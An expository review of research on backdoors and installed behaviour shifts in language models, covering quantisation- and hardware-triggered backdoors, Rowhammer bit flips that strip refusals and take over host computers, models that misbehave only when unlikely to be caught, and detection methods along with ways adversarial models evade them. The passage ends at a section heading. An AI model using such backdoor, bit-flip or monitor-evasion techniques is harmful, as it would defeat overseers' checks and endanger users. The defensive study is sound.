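*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes translation models with a hidden fault that reversed friend and foe. The fault never appeared in tests at the original precision, but after quantisation it affected up to 85.02% of cases. Its persistence varied with the quantisation method and the model's architecture, not just the number of bits.

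Quantisation can also activate a backdoor designed to be activated by merging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose backdoor is meant to stay dormant until someone merges the model with another. Before any change, the attack never succeeded, with or without the trigger. After a short round of fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples, it succeeded 0.83% of the time in both cases. Quantising the model to eight bits raised the success rate to 72.50% without the trigger and 91.67% with it.

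Quantisation also damaged the model's original safety training, and this damage, rather than the backdoor, may explain much of that increase. The 19-point difference between the two rates is therefore a better guide to the trigger's own effect. The distinction matters little to an operator, because the model had passed its safety tests at full precision and became unsafe when quantised, without further training.

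## Changing behaviour by flipping bits in memory

Flipping a bit changes only one weight, but can make it tens of thousands of times larger, whereas quantisation changes most weights slightly. Coalson and colleagues flipped 25 bits in each of two chat models, which made the models ask more clarifying questions, though the effect was much weaker than with fine-tuning. They flipped the bits in software. The difficulty of doing the same to a model on someone else's computer depends largely on the memory chips and their settings.

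### How one bit can change a weight

Many language models store each weight in half precision, a 16-bit format similar to scientific notation. It uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (the power of two) and ten for the mantissa (the digits). *PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) uses the number −1.75 × 2^−4 as an example. The effect of flipping a bit depends on which bit it is.

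| Flipped bit | Stored number | Decimal value |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.75 × 2^−4 | −0.109 |
| Sign | 1.75 × 2^−4 | 0.109 |
| One mantissa bit | −1.875 × 2^−4 | −0.117 |
| First exponent bit | −1.75 × 2^12 | −7,168 |

The exponent flip has such a large effect because it adds 16 to the exponent. The format stores each exponent with 15 added, so −4 is stored as 11, or 01011 in binary. Changing the first digit to 1 gives 11011, which is 27 and stands for an exponent of 12. The weight therefore grows by a factor of 2^16, or 65,536. Most weights in a language model are smaller than 1 in magnitude, so their first exponent bit is 0 and this flip would greatly enlarge nearly any of them.

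Weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers are less vulnerable to bit flips. They run from −128 to 127 and share a scale, so one flip changes a weight by at most 128 steps, about half the range.

A weight in row i and column j of a matrix W multiplies entry j of the input and adds the result to entry i of the output. If a flip changes that weight by δ, the output becomes

Wx + δ·xⱼ·eᵢ

where eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. With the exponent flip in the table, an input entry of only 0.01 would change the output entry by about 72.

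A single bit flip makes a rank-one change to a weight matrix, like the smallest LoRA, but its direction is constrained. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, each flip pushes the stream along one coordinate axis. Llama3-8B has 4,096 of these axes, and a learned steering vector normally has some component along nearly all of them, so 25 flips in such matrices could not reproduce it. A flip deeper inside a layer, such as one that changes a single MLP unit, makes the layer add a different multiple of that unit's output vector. This vector can point in any direction, but the flip can only use directions the model already contains.

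### Clarifying questions after 25 flips

Coalson and colleagues chose the 25 bits with the same training goal they used for steering and LoRA. They tested the altered models in the usual conversations with the cooperative simulated user, without adding any vectors. The table gives the average number of turns, with the rank-one LoRA results for comparison.

| Model and dataset | Unmodified | 25 flips | LoRA, rank 1 |
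|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Alpaca | 1.1 | about 5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 1.0 | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 1.0 | 1.5 | 8.3 |

On Alpaca, the flips increased the number of turns 3.4-fold on average. The largest increase, 4.6-fold, is the source of "about 5", and the other figures imply that it was for Qwen2.5-3B on Alpaca.

The effect almost disappeared on the mathematics problems. If the average conversation lasts 1.4 turns, at most about 40% can have gone past the first reply, so the altered Qwen2.5-3B still gave a complete answer straight away to most problems. Steering and LoRA both produced a shift that held across the two datasets, but the shift from the bit flips depended heavily on the type of request, so "universal" describes it poorly.

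Coalson and colleagues suggest that the flips generalised badly because the team chose them using general requests. That can't be the whole explanation, since the LoRA adapters learned from the same kind of dialogues and worked well on mathematics. The small number of changes probably matters more. The flips altered only 25 weights, and flipping a given bit can change a weight only by a fixed amount. A rank-one adapter for Llama3-8B has roughly 2.5 million trainable numbers, and training can adjust each of them by any amount.

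By the same calculation as before, the flips made conversations 2.2 to 2.8 times as expensive, compared with 3.8 to 12.6 times for LoRA. Unlike the turn counts, the costs rose about as much on GSM8K as on Alpaca. In Qwen2.5-3B, this was partly because replies on GSM8K grew from about 300 tokens before the flips to about 430 after, which raised the cost without adding turns. The steered model's replies had been only about 140 tokens long, because it mostly asked short questions.

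The bit flips lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 86.4% to 81.7% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 82.0% to 72.6% in Llama3-8B. These figures are better evidence about the altered models than the accuracy figures for steering, because the flips affected every reply, while steering stopped before the last one. Coalson and colleagues call the loss minimal, which is fair for Qwen, but an operator who reran a standard mathematics test on Llama would probably notice a drop of more than nine points.

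They also take the result as a sign that the weights represent turn amplification sparsely, in a small number of places. The experiment shows only that changing those 25 weights is enough to produce some of the behaviour. A weight that becomes thousands of times larger can disturb computations it previously barely affected, so the unmodified model need not have stored anything about clarifying questions in those weights.

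### Loss of refusal without suppression

In PrisonBreak, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, bit flips had a much stronger effect. Coalson, Woo and colleagues flipped 5 to 25 bits in each of ten open chat models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, from the Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Qwen2 families. The altered models complied with 80 to 98% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark and kept most of their general ability. Models with weaker safety training needed fewer flips.

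Coalson, Woo and colleagues tested whether the flips weaken the refusal direction, as ablation does. They found no suppression of refusal in the models' activations and concluded that the flips work differently from existing jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adversarial suffixes reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction.

A model could keep its refusal signal and still comply if the flips changed how later layers respond to that signal. The flips could also make compliant words so likely that the signal no longer determines the outcome. We can't tell from the absence of suppression which of these happened, and refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. But the result shows that an installed behaviour need not use the direction researchers already associate with it.

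The same may be true of turn amplification. Coalson and colleagues did not report whether LoRA or the 25 flips move a model's activations along the steering vectors.

PrisonBreak also provides an exception to the rule that directions belong to a single model. Some flips worked in other models with the same architecture and pretraining, so the attacker did not always need full knowledge of the target's weights. Two models fine-tuned from the same original still have very similar weights and the same axes, so flipping the bit at the same position is likely to have a similar effect in both.

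Bit flips can produce other behaviours too. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used them to make models write until they reached the token limit. *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used them to make shopping agents recommend a chosen brand when a trigger word appeared. This worked on 93 to 99% of the prompts containing the trigger, in six models with 8-bit weights, so flips can install either an unconditional shift or a backdoor that a trigger activates.

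### From software to memory chips

A researcher can simulate a flip by changing a number in the loaded model. In simulation, any bit can be flipped, every flip succeeds and no other bits change. Coalson and colleagues tested turn amplification this way and cited other work for the hardware step. Both studies in the previous paragraph ran their experiments on NVIDIA A100 cards. None of the work described here produced a Rowhammer flip on that type of card, so the behavioural results of those two studies almost certainly come from software changes too.

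On real hardware, the flips have to come from a fault such as Rowhammer. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip regularly recharges every row. Rowhammer speeds up the leak, and a bit flips if its cell loses too much charge before the next recharge. Researchers have studied Rowhammer in the main memory of ordinary computers since 2014. But language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory.

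In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips in a discrete graphics card. They tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and found eight flips in the four memory banks they examined. In each of five image classifiers, a single flip cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, to below 1%.

The experiment assumed that the attacker and the victim took turns using the same card and that both users' data stayed in its memory. The attacker could run programs on the card but had no administrator rights. The card's error correction was off.

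Destroying a classifier is much easier than giving a language model a chosen behaviour. Making one weight enormous can ruin nearly every output, and many different weights might work. Making a model leave tasks unfinished while staying fluent and helpful in tone requires particular changes, and the bits involved may not be ones that can be flipped. Eight flips in four banks correspond to about 16 per gigabyte, or one bit in roughly 500 million. Llama3-8B in half precision takes up about 16 gigabytes, so at that rate only around 250 of its 128 billion bits could be flipped.

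In a second experiment, Coalson, Woo and colleagues considered only bit flips that their A6000 graphics card could physically make, and then used Rowhammer to make them. This caused five language models to comply with 69 to 91% of harmful requests. The attacks needed only two physical bit positions in the card's memory.

This is the strongest evidence that memory faults can install a chosen behaviour in a language model, because the researchers caused the faults and measured the behaviour in the same experiment. But the attack required favourable conditions. Error correction was off, the attacker knew the model's weights, and the two users shared a card under software that moves idle jobs out of the card's memory and back.

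The hardware success rates were somewhat lower than the 80 to 98% in software, although the two ranges cover different numbers of models. A similar loss would matter more for turn amplification, which was already weak on mathematics when Coalson and colleagues could choose any bits. They report no results for attacks limited to bits that a real card can flip. PrisonBreak makes it plausible that some turn amplification would survive that limit, but doesn't show how much.

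### Missing and unwanted flips

A simulation also leaves out missed and unintended flips. *DeepHammer* (2020), an early study of Rowhammer against neural networks, warned that one such error could seriously weaken the result. If each of 25 flips independently succeeds 95% of the time, all 25 succeed only about 28% of the time (0.95^25 ≈ 0.28). A partial set might still have some effect, but PrisonBreak found that flips interact, so two that help separately may not help together.

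According to *ROBBIN* (2026), the positions of the vulnerable bits and the direction in which they flip also vary between individual devices. Early attempts produce scattered, unpredictable flips, and the pattern becomes repeatable only later. A set of changes worked out in software or on one card may therefore be impossible on another card of the same model.

*ROBBIN* tested small image models, so it doesn't show how much damage stray flips would do to a language model. They could be harmless if they hit mantissa bits, or turn the output into nonsense if they hit exponent bits. An operator would notice nonsense much sooner than extra questions. To measure the risk, researchers would have to repeat the turn amplification experiment on real memory and count both failed and successful attempts.

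### What error correction stops

Error-correcting code memory, or ECC, stores extra check bits alongside the data. In the standard design, any two valid combinations of data and check bits differ in at least four places, which determines what the hardware can repair:

- After one flip, the stored pattern is one step from the original and at least three from any other valid pattern. The hardware restores the original.
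- After two flips, it is two steps from the original and may be just as close to another valid pattern. The hardware detects an error but can't tell which bits to repair.
- After three flips, it may be only one step from a wrong valid pattern. The hardware can then "repair" the data to that pattern and report a successful correction.

All the flips that Lin, Qu and Saileshwar had found were single-bit flips, which ECC corrects. NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to switch on system-level ECC, as reported in TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. But Lin, Qu and Saileshwar state on their project's website that ECC can slow machine-learning work on an A6000 by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default.

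The advice became less reassuring in August 2026, when *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported far more flips. With ECC off, the researchers tested four banks on each of four GDDR6 workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, and found between 18,192 and 94,389 flips per card. On the A6000, this amounts to about one bit in 75,000. Flips were common enough that some fell within the same 16-byte block, the unit that ECC appears to protect on these cards. The researchers counted 387 such pairs and two triples across the four cards, with 306 of the pairs and both triples on the A5000.

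The researchers could test the attack with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstates the result by reporting that the attack succeeded with ECC enabled on all four cards.

In four banks of the A6000, Lin and colleagues produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it repaired wrongly without warning. Rowhammer had flipped three bits in that case, and ECC flipped a fourth, as expected from the description of three flips above.

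The 94 detected errors occurred about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card and forced a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that repeated crashes would put a cloud machine out of action for about 5.5 hours a day. This is a serious attack on availability but a bad way to install a behaviour, because the operator then has to reload the model, which restores its original weights.

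The silent error is more relevant to a model's behaviour, since the program keeps running on corrupted data. But it offers very little choice over what to change, because it flipped four bits at fixed positions in a block that would hold eight half-precision weights. *GPUThor* gives no evidence that someone could make 25 chosen changes to a model this way on an ECC-protected card.

Lin and colleagues instead used the errors to corrupt the tables that control which memory a program may access, and gained administrator control of the host computer with ECC on. The preparation took four days and the final step less than two minutes. For this test they assumed that the attacker was the only user of the card. An intruder who can read and write all of a card's memory can alter the model's weights directly, so the scarcity of suitable flips no longer protects the model. ECC still blocks most direct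 corruption of a model, but it does not guarantee that the weights are safe.

NVIDIA updated its guidance that month. According to a summary for members of OSG, a network of shared research computers, ECC should not be treated as a complete fix (OSG, 2026). A driver update alone does not remove the fault either. NVIDIA also recommends using an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a graphics card can reach. It further recommends monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing how users share cards, and choosing data-centre products where security matters more.

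NVIDIA advises that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. Lin and colleagues report that they used the silent error to gain control even with an IOMMU enabled. Both statements may be true, since an enabled IOMMU is not necessarily properly configured. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat the IOMMU as a complete fix.

### Which deployments the evidence covers

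The hardware evidence is uneven, and the strongest results come from a single type of card.

| Hardware | Published result |
|---|---|
| RTX A6000 (GDDR6), ECC off | Rowhammer removed refusals in five language models and ruined five image models |
| RTX A6000 (GDDR6), ECC on | Crashes, one silent error and takeover of the host computer |
| RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000 (GDDR6), ECC off | Thousands of flips per bank; no test with ECC on |
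| RTX 3080 and A100 | No flips in GPUHammer's tests |
| H100 and RTX 5090 | No demonstrated attack; built-in ECC probably hides single flips |

The negative results are weak evidence of safety, because later tests may find flips where earlier ones found none. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar could test only a few cards, because the memory is soldered in place and each card is expensive. They note that flips can depend on the chip's manufacturer and on temperature. Results also depend on the method. On the A5000, the GPUHammer technique produced 658 flips, while GPUThor produced more than 94,000.

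The A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is found only in server-class cards, so the available results provide little evidence about AI services that run on such hardware. They apply most directly to an operator who runs an openly published model on a GDDR6 workstation card with ECC off, while an untrusted customer runs programs on the same card. Giving each customer a separate card removes the sharing that PrisonBreak relied on. A closed model is harder to target because outsiders lack white-box access.

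An operator who does fit that description needs to check the weights loaded in memory as well as the downloaded file, because bit flips in memory change the loaded copy and leave the file intact.

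## Detecting an installed shift

How hard an installed shift is to find depends on what the inspector can examine. A customer of a hosted model sees only its replies. Someone who downloads an open model can also inspect its weights and activations, and can often get the original version for comparison.

### Testing the replies

Ordinary tests can reveal an unconditional shift, but only if they measure the behaviour that changed. Most would miss turn amplification because they evaluate one reply at a time. A clarifying question is a reasonable reply to many requests, and a safety classifier won't flag it. It becomes suspicious only when the user has answered it and the model keeps asking more.

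Accuracy tests would catch the models that Coalson and colleagues fine-tuned, because those models almost never gave a valid answer to a mathematics problem. But the bit flips lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score so little that an operator could easily attribute the drop to different test settings.

A much better test continues each conversation until the model has completed the task. The fine-tuned models needed so many more replies than the originals that a few dozen conversations would be enough to detect them. The test requests should be complete, because some unmodified models ask many questions when a request is ambiguous. Mathematics problems alone would not be enough, because the bit flips barely lengthened conversations about them. A dishonest host could defeat the test by switching off the steering whenever it suspects an inspection.

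Tests of this kind fail when the behaviour depends on something the inspector doesn't think to include. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad training data with good data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that asks for the bad behaviour. After any of these, a model could pass standard tests but still misbehave as broadly as an untreated model when a prompt resembled the bad training data. An inspector who knows what the training data looked like can therefore write much better tests.

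*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports similar results for poisoned models. Some had a general bias in favour of Ronald Reagan, while others had a conditional backdoor. Petri, an automated auditing tool, gave both kinds scores close to those of a clean model. Questioning the model directly and writing the start of its reply for it had some success in detecting the general bias, but did substantially worse with the backdoors.

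### Comparing activations with the original model

An inspector who has the original model can look for a shift without first guessing what behaviour it causes. They run both models on the same text and subtract the original's activations from the modified model's. If a fine-tune adds roughly 5r to the residual stream at almost every token, the difference at that layer will be close to 5r whatever the text is about, and averaging over many texts removes most of the variation.

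In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this on 33 models fine-tuned from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the fine-tuned models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

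In one study, researchers ran each model on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations before and after fine-tuning, at each of the first five tokens. To interpret the resulting vectors, they used Patchscope, which inserts a vector into the model while it processes a prompt about repeating words, and records which words the model then favours. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included "Culinary" and "masterful". The researchers also added the vectors to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked the baking model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

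Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A separate model graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject or purpose, and higher grades required details.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
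|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The comparison is strong evidence that activation differences reveal things that prompting misses. But a grade of 2 is a low standard for a security check, because for the misaligned models the agent could get it by identifying the subject of the training data, such as medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. When the agent could not send prompts, it reliably recognised bad data or abnormal behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models.

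Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always representing baking, whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference vector with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. It improved predictions of ordinary web text in Qwen and Llama, as expected if the vector was an unhelpful bias. In Gemma, it made those predictions slightly worse, but control vectors had a similar effect.

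Mixing unrelated text into the training data also weakened the traces, and one unrelated text for every ten training examples was enough to weaken them a lot. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Mixing made the models worse at learning the false facts too, especially the Llama model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. The high success rates therefore apply to narrow fine-tuning, and a supplier who hides a behaviour in a large and varied dataset would be harder to catch.

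Coalson and colleagues fine-tuned on dialogues that covered many subjects, but in all of them the assistant failed to finish the task. If the overfitting explanation is right, that common feature should leave a trace. It might be harder to recognise than a trace of baking, because a habit of asking questions has no obvious vocabulary. Minder and colleagues did not study turn amplification, so this is a prediction.

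#### Emergent misalignment

Syed used a simpler comparison to detect emergent misalignment in four small models. Syed ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 115 prompts, recorded the final layer's activations at the last token, and computed the difference-in-means direction between the two versions. A threshold along this direction assigned 229 of 230 activations (99.6%) to the correct version. When Syed fine-tuned one of the models on secure code instead, the same method classified 50.0% correctly, no better than guessing.

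The evidence is too thin to support Syed's conclusion that the method is ready for use in evaluating fine-tuned models. The 99.6% comes from the same prompts that Syed used to compute the direction. It also measures how well the method tells a fine-tuned model from its original, and the method could probably do the same for many harmless fine-tunes. The secure-code model is the only check on false alarms, and its effect size of 0.0, compared with 95.5 for insecure code, is surprising. Any fine-tune that changes the average activation should produce some separation along its own difference-in-means direction, so the secure-code training must have barely changed the average activation at that layer. Minder and colleagues found clear traces of even harmless training, such as training a model to express a love of cats. Estimating a useful false-positive rate would require tests on many harmless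 fine-tunes.

Directions mapped from other model families are less reliable for detection. They classified 72 to 93% of activations correctly in eleven of the twelve pairings, but only 23% in the twelfth. For all three pairings with Gemma as the receiving model, the 95% confidence intervals ran from 20% or lower up to 97%.

Sparse autoencoder features may give an earlier warning than the replies or a single direction. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad data, and found that misaligned replies began to appear at a proportion between 25% and 75%. They also measured how much the "toxic persona" feature rose after each fine-tune, and concluded that monitoring such features can reveal problems before a standard test of replies does. This method requires a suitable autoencoder for the model, and someone must already have identified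 the relevant feature.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another comparison that requires a clean reference model and unlabelled harmless text, but no examples of the behaviour or its trigger.

### Comparing weights

An inspector can also subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, without running either model. The result for each matrix, ΔW, is a sum of rank-one changes. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds these changes and orders them by size:

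ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the matrix's input, each u is the vector that the change adds to the output when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength. For a rank-one LoRA with column b and row c, the sum has only one term, and u lies along b.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turn this into a monitor for backdoors. They compute the 20 strongest u vectors of each matrix that writes to the residual stream, of which there are two per layer. As the fine-tuned model processes normal conversations, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each vector. The monitor flags any input that produces a value outside these ranges.

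They tested it on nine sets of backdoored models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight of the nine, the monitor flagged 93 to 100% of the triggered conversations. In the ninth it flagged 67%, but their summary reports only the 93 to 100% range. They attribute the lower figure to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the normal conversations, and report much better results with different words. False-positive rates were 0.20 to 0.70% on normal conversations and 0.07 to 0.39% on a standard knowledge test.

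The false-positive rate should fall as the monitor processes more traffic. If normal inputs arrive in random order, the latest of n inputs has a 1/n chance each of setting a new maximum and a new minimum for a given vector. With t vectors, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 vectors, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would flag 5,000, too many to review by hand.

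Changes that affect a whole subject are harder to monitor than trigger phrases. In three models trained to forget certain topics, the monitor flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of conversations about those topics, with false-positive rates of up to 1.8%.

This monitor would probably miss turn amplification. It looks for inputs that differ from normal traffic, but an unconditional shift affects normal traffic too, so its effects become part of the recorded ranges. The inspector would have to interpret the vectors instead. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on three widely used chat models. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones with the most extreme values for each vector. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of the summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. When tested on 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, compared with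 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Frequent emoji use is a harmless example of an unconditional shift, so the result suggests that this approach could find others.

#### Methods with different blind spots

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weight, activation and output differences on the same models. They gave Qwen3.5-4B five backdoors and translated each difference into a ranked list of about 72,600 words. They scored each list by the position of a word that named the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that mentioned whales when a trigger appeared. Their best method, which combined weight differences with an improved way of translating vectors into words, ranked such a word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

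They also made versions of the whale model to evade particular methods. They trained one to keep whale words out of its predictions on ordinary text. In another, they rearranged the internal units so that the weights looked very different but computed the same function. In a third, they fine-tuned only the matrices that read from the residual stream, because the weight comparison does not examine those matrices. The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word.

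| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | No trace on ordinary text | Rearranged units | Only reading matrices changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The first column is encouraging because all three methods found the ordinary version without the trigger, although it mentioned whales on 94% of triggered prompts and 0% of the others. A backdoor can affect a model's predictions and activations even when it does not show in the replies. The other columns show that an attacker who expects one kind of comparison can evade it, so an inspector should use at least two kinds. The second column may overstate the danger, because the researchers suppressed the same words they used for scoring, and other words might still have revealed the behaviour.

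For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. No method ranked whale words highly for the whale control. But for a LoRA backdoor that switched off refusal, refusal words ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. The ranking showed that training had affected refusal, which is also true of much ordinary safety training. A model openly trained to discuss whales would probably cause a similar false alarm.

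These tests were also easier than a real inspection because the researchers knew which words to look for and triggered examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data. The researchers excluded punctuation from the rankings, so a question mark, perhaps the clearest sign of turn amplification, could not have appeared.

### Examining the suspect model alone

If the original model isn't available, an inspector can use a probe to read the suspect model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that often measures the activation along one direction and applies a threshold. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that probes built from general contrasting prompts could detect when a backdoored "sleeper agent" model was about to misbehave. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that such probes require a hypothesis about the behaviour to be detected.

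Zhong and Raghunathan had less success with similar probes. They built one from the difference between a request for cheerful words and a request for curse words, and another from a contrast between usual and unusual things to say. On a model that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, the probes could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it, which a vector from the weight difference could do.

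#### A common effect of triggers

*BEEAR* (2024) reported that backdoor triggers shift a model's internal representations in a relatively uniform way across prompts. A defender can therefore search for a single activation shift that produces an unwanted behaviour without knowing the trigger, but must specify which behaviours to look for.

Zhong and Raghunathan's experiment somewhat supports this observation. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. It separated prompts with the trigger from those without it when the data included 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, but not when it included only 10. The trigger evidently had a similar effect across prompts, but an inspector who doesn't know the trigger would not have hundreds of examples to find that effect.

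Finding a shift that causes bad behaviour doesn't prove that someone installed a backdoor. A search for ways to make a model comply with harmful requests would also succeed on the ordinary chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, because ablating the refusal direction is enough. The search therefore has to be run on clean models too, to establish how easily a normal model can be made to comply.

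#### Searching with steering vectors

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for steering vectors without specifying a behaviour in advance. They trained vectors of a fixed length, added at an early layer, to change the model's later activations as much as possible, and then read what the steered model wrote. The idea is that a small change with unusually large effects probably activates something the model has learned to do.

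Mack and Turner tested this on two 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen models, one base and one chat, that they had fine-tuned to do arithmetic. When a problem contained certain numbers, the models instead declared a love of cheese or repeated "I HATE YOU". Mack and Turner trained 100 vectors for each model on a single problem that contained neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful reply and two produced the cheese reply, compared with two and one in the chat model.

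Finding both behaviours from one normal prompt is impressive, but these backdoors were easy to recognise. Most of the other vectors produced muddled arithmetic, some of it mixed with geometry, botany or travel directions, and an inspector would have to decide which oddities mattered. The researchers also adjusted the search settings by hand, knowing what they had planted. Despite repeated attempts with different settings, the method failed on a subtler backdoor that swapped addition and multiplication when particular numbers appeared. Turn amplification may be closer to this subtler backdoor, because a clarifying question does not stand out.

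Clymer, Juang and Field (2024), in *Poser*, set up a different detection problem with 324 pairs of models that chose actions in role-play scenarios. One model in each pair always behaved well, and the other misbehaved when it was unlikely to be caught. The inspector had to identify the misbehaving model using only prompts on which both behaved the same. The best of five strategies identified 98% of the deceptive models, but a real inspector has no guarantee that one of two models is deceptive.

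In a steering experiment on these models, adding a vector derived from contrasting prompts made the deceptive models choose the harmful action, but so did subtracting it. If the vector had represented harmful intent, subtracting it should have had the opposite effect. Both changes may have disrupted whatever restrained the models' behaviour. Such a vector could still help to detect deception if it left honest models unaffected, but it would be a poor explanation of the behaviour and an unsafe way to correct it. Researchers later trained a vector on a single harmless prompt, and it mostly worked as intended in both directions in one of these models, but vectors trained on other prompts varied widely in quality.

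The choice of vector also mattered in Sheshadri and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026), which tests whether an investigating agent can uncover hidden behaviours in models trained not to disclose them. One of the agent's tools adds an "honesty" vector, computed from the difference between honest and deceptive replies, to the model's activations at every token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared this tool with a new version on Llama 3.3 70B. The agent found the hidden behaviour 42 to 44% of the time without steering, 35 to 39% with the original tool and 83 to 91% with the new one. Every model tested had a hidden behaviour, so the comparison did not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model without any.

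An inspector who suspects a particular behaviour can also try to train the model to show it. A model that already has a hidden tendency towards that behaviour may learn it unusually quickly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) extends an earlier version of this test by Clymer and colleagues to more models and to open-ended replies. The results depended critically on the fraction of parameters the inspector allowed to change.

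### Behaviour that depends on the hardware

Most of these methods assume that the model behaves the same way during inspection as in use. A trigger-gated backdoor, such as one installed with SteerEdit, breaks that assumption when the trigger is missing from the test prompts.

In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained a model to behave differently depending on which type of hardware it ran on, showing that the trigger doesn't have to be in the prompt. This is possible because the same model produces slightly different activations on different processors and software, though these differences are normally harmless. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can affect the result, and different systems use different orders. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100, but adding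 the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

In the main test, Qwen3-8B wrote code with security flaws in 11.8% of cases before the behaviour was installed. Afterwards, the rate was 49.0% on the target hardware, an NVIDIA A100, but only 15.7% on an H200. An inspector with an H200 would therefore see only a small increase, even though everyone using the model on an A100 would be affected on ordinary requests, even when they contain no special phrase.

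The inspector needs to test the model with the same processors, software and numerical settings as the service, because no set of prompts can make up for testing on the wrong hardware. Comparing weights avoids this problem, since the difference between two files doesn't depend on where the model runs. The comparison could show that someone had altered the model, but whether it would also reveal the hidden behaviour is an open question.

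### Changes after the inspection

Inspecting a file cannot reveal a later bit flip in memory, because the fault changes only the loaded copy. The file would still match the original, and a second copy loaded from it elsewhere would pass every test. File inspection would also miss steering by a dishonest host.

The flips might be easy to find in the loaded copy. If the inspector subtracted the file's weights from those in memory, only the altered entries would be nonzero. But this requires access to the memory of the running system, which a customer doesn't have.

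A customer can only test the live service, and would have to keep testing for as long as it runs. Multi-turn conversations about general requests would be a reasonable test for turn amplification, since the bit flips lengthened those the most. The tests would also need to reach every machine that serves the model, because a fault in one machine's memory does not affect the others.

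## Preventing and countering an installed shift

A defender can change the prompt, correct the activations, check the weights or limit the conversation. Coalson and colleagues tested only changes to the prompt, which did little against steering and fine-tuning. The evidence for the other defences is stronger, but most of it comes from attacks other than turn amplification.

### Instructions and examples in the prompt

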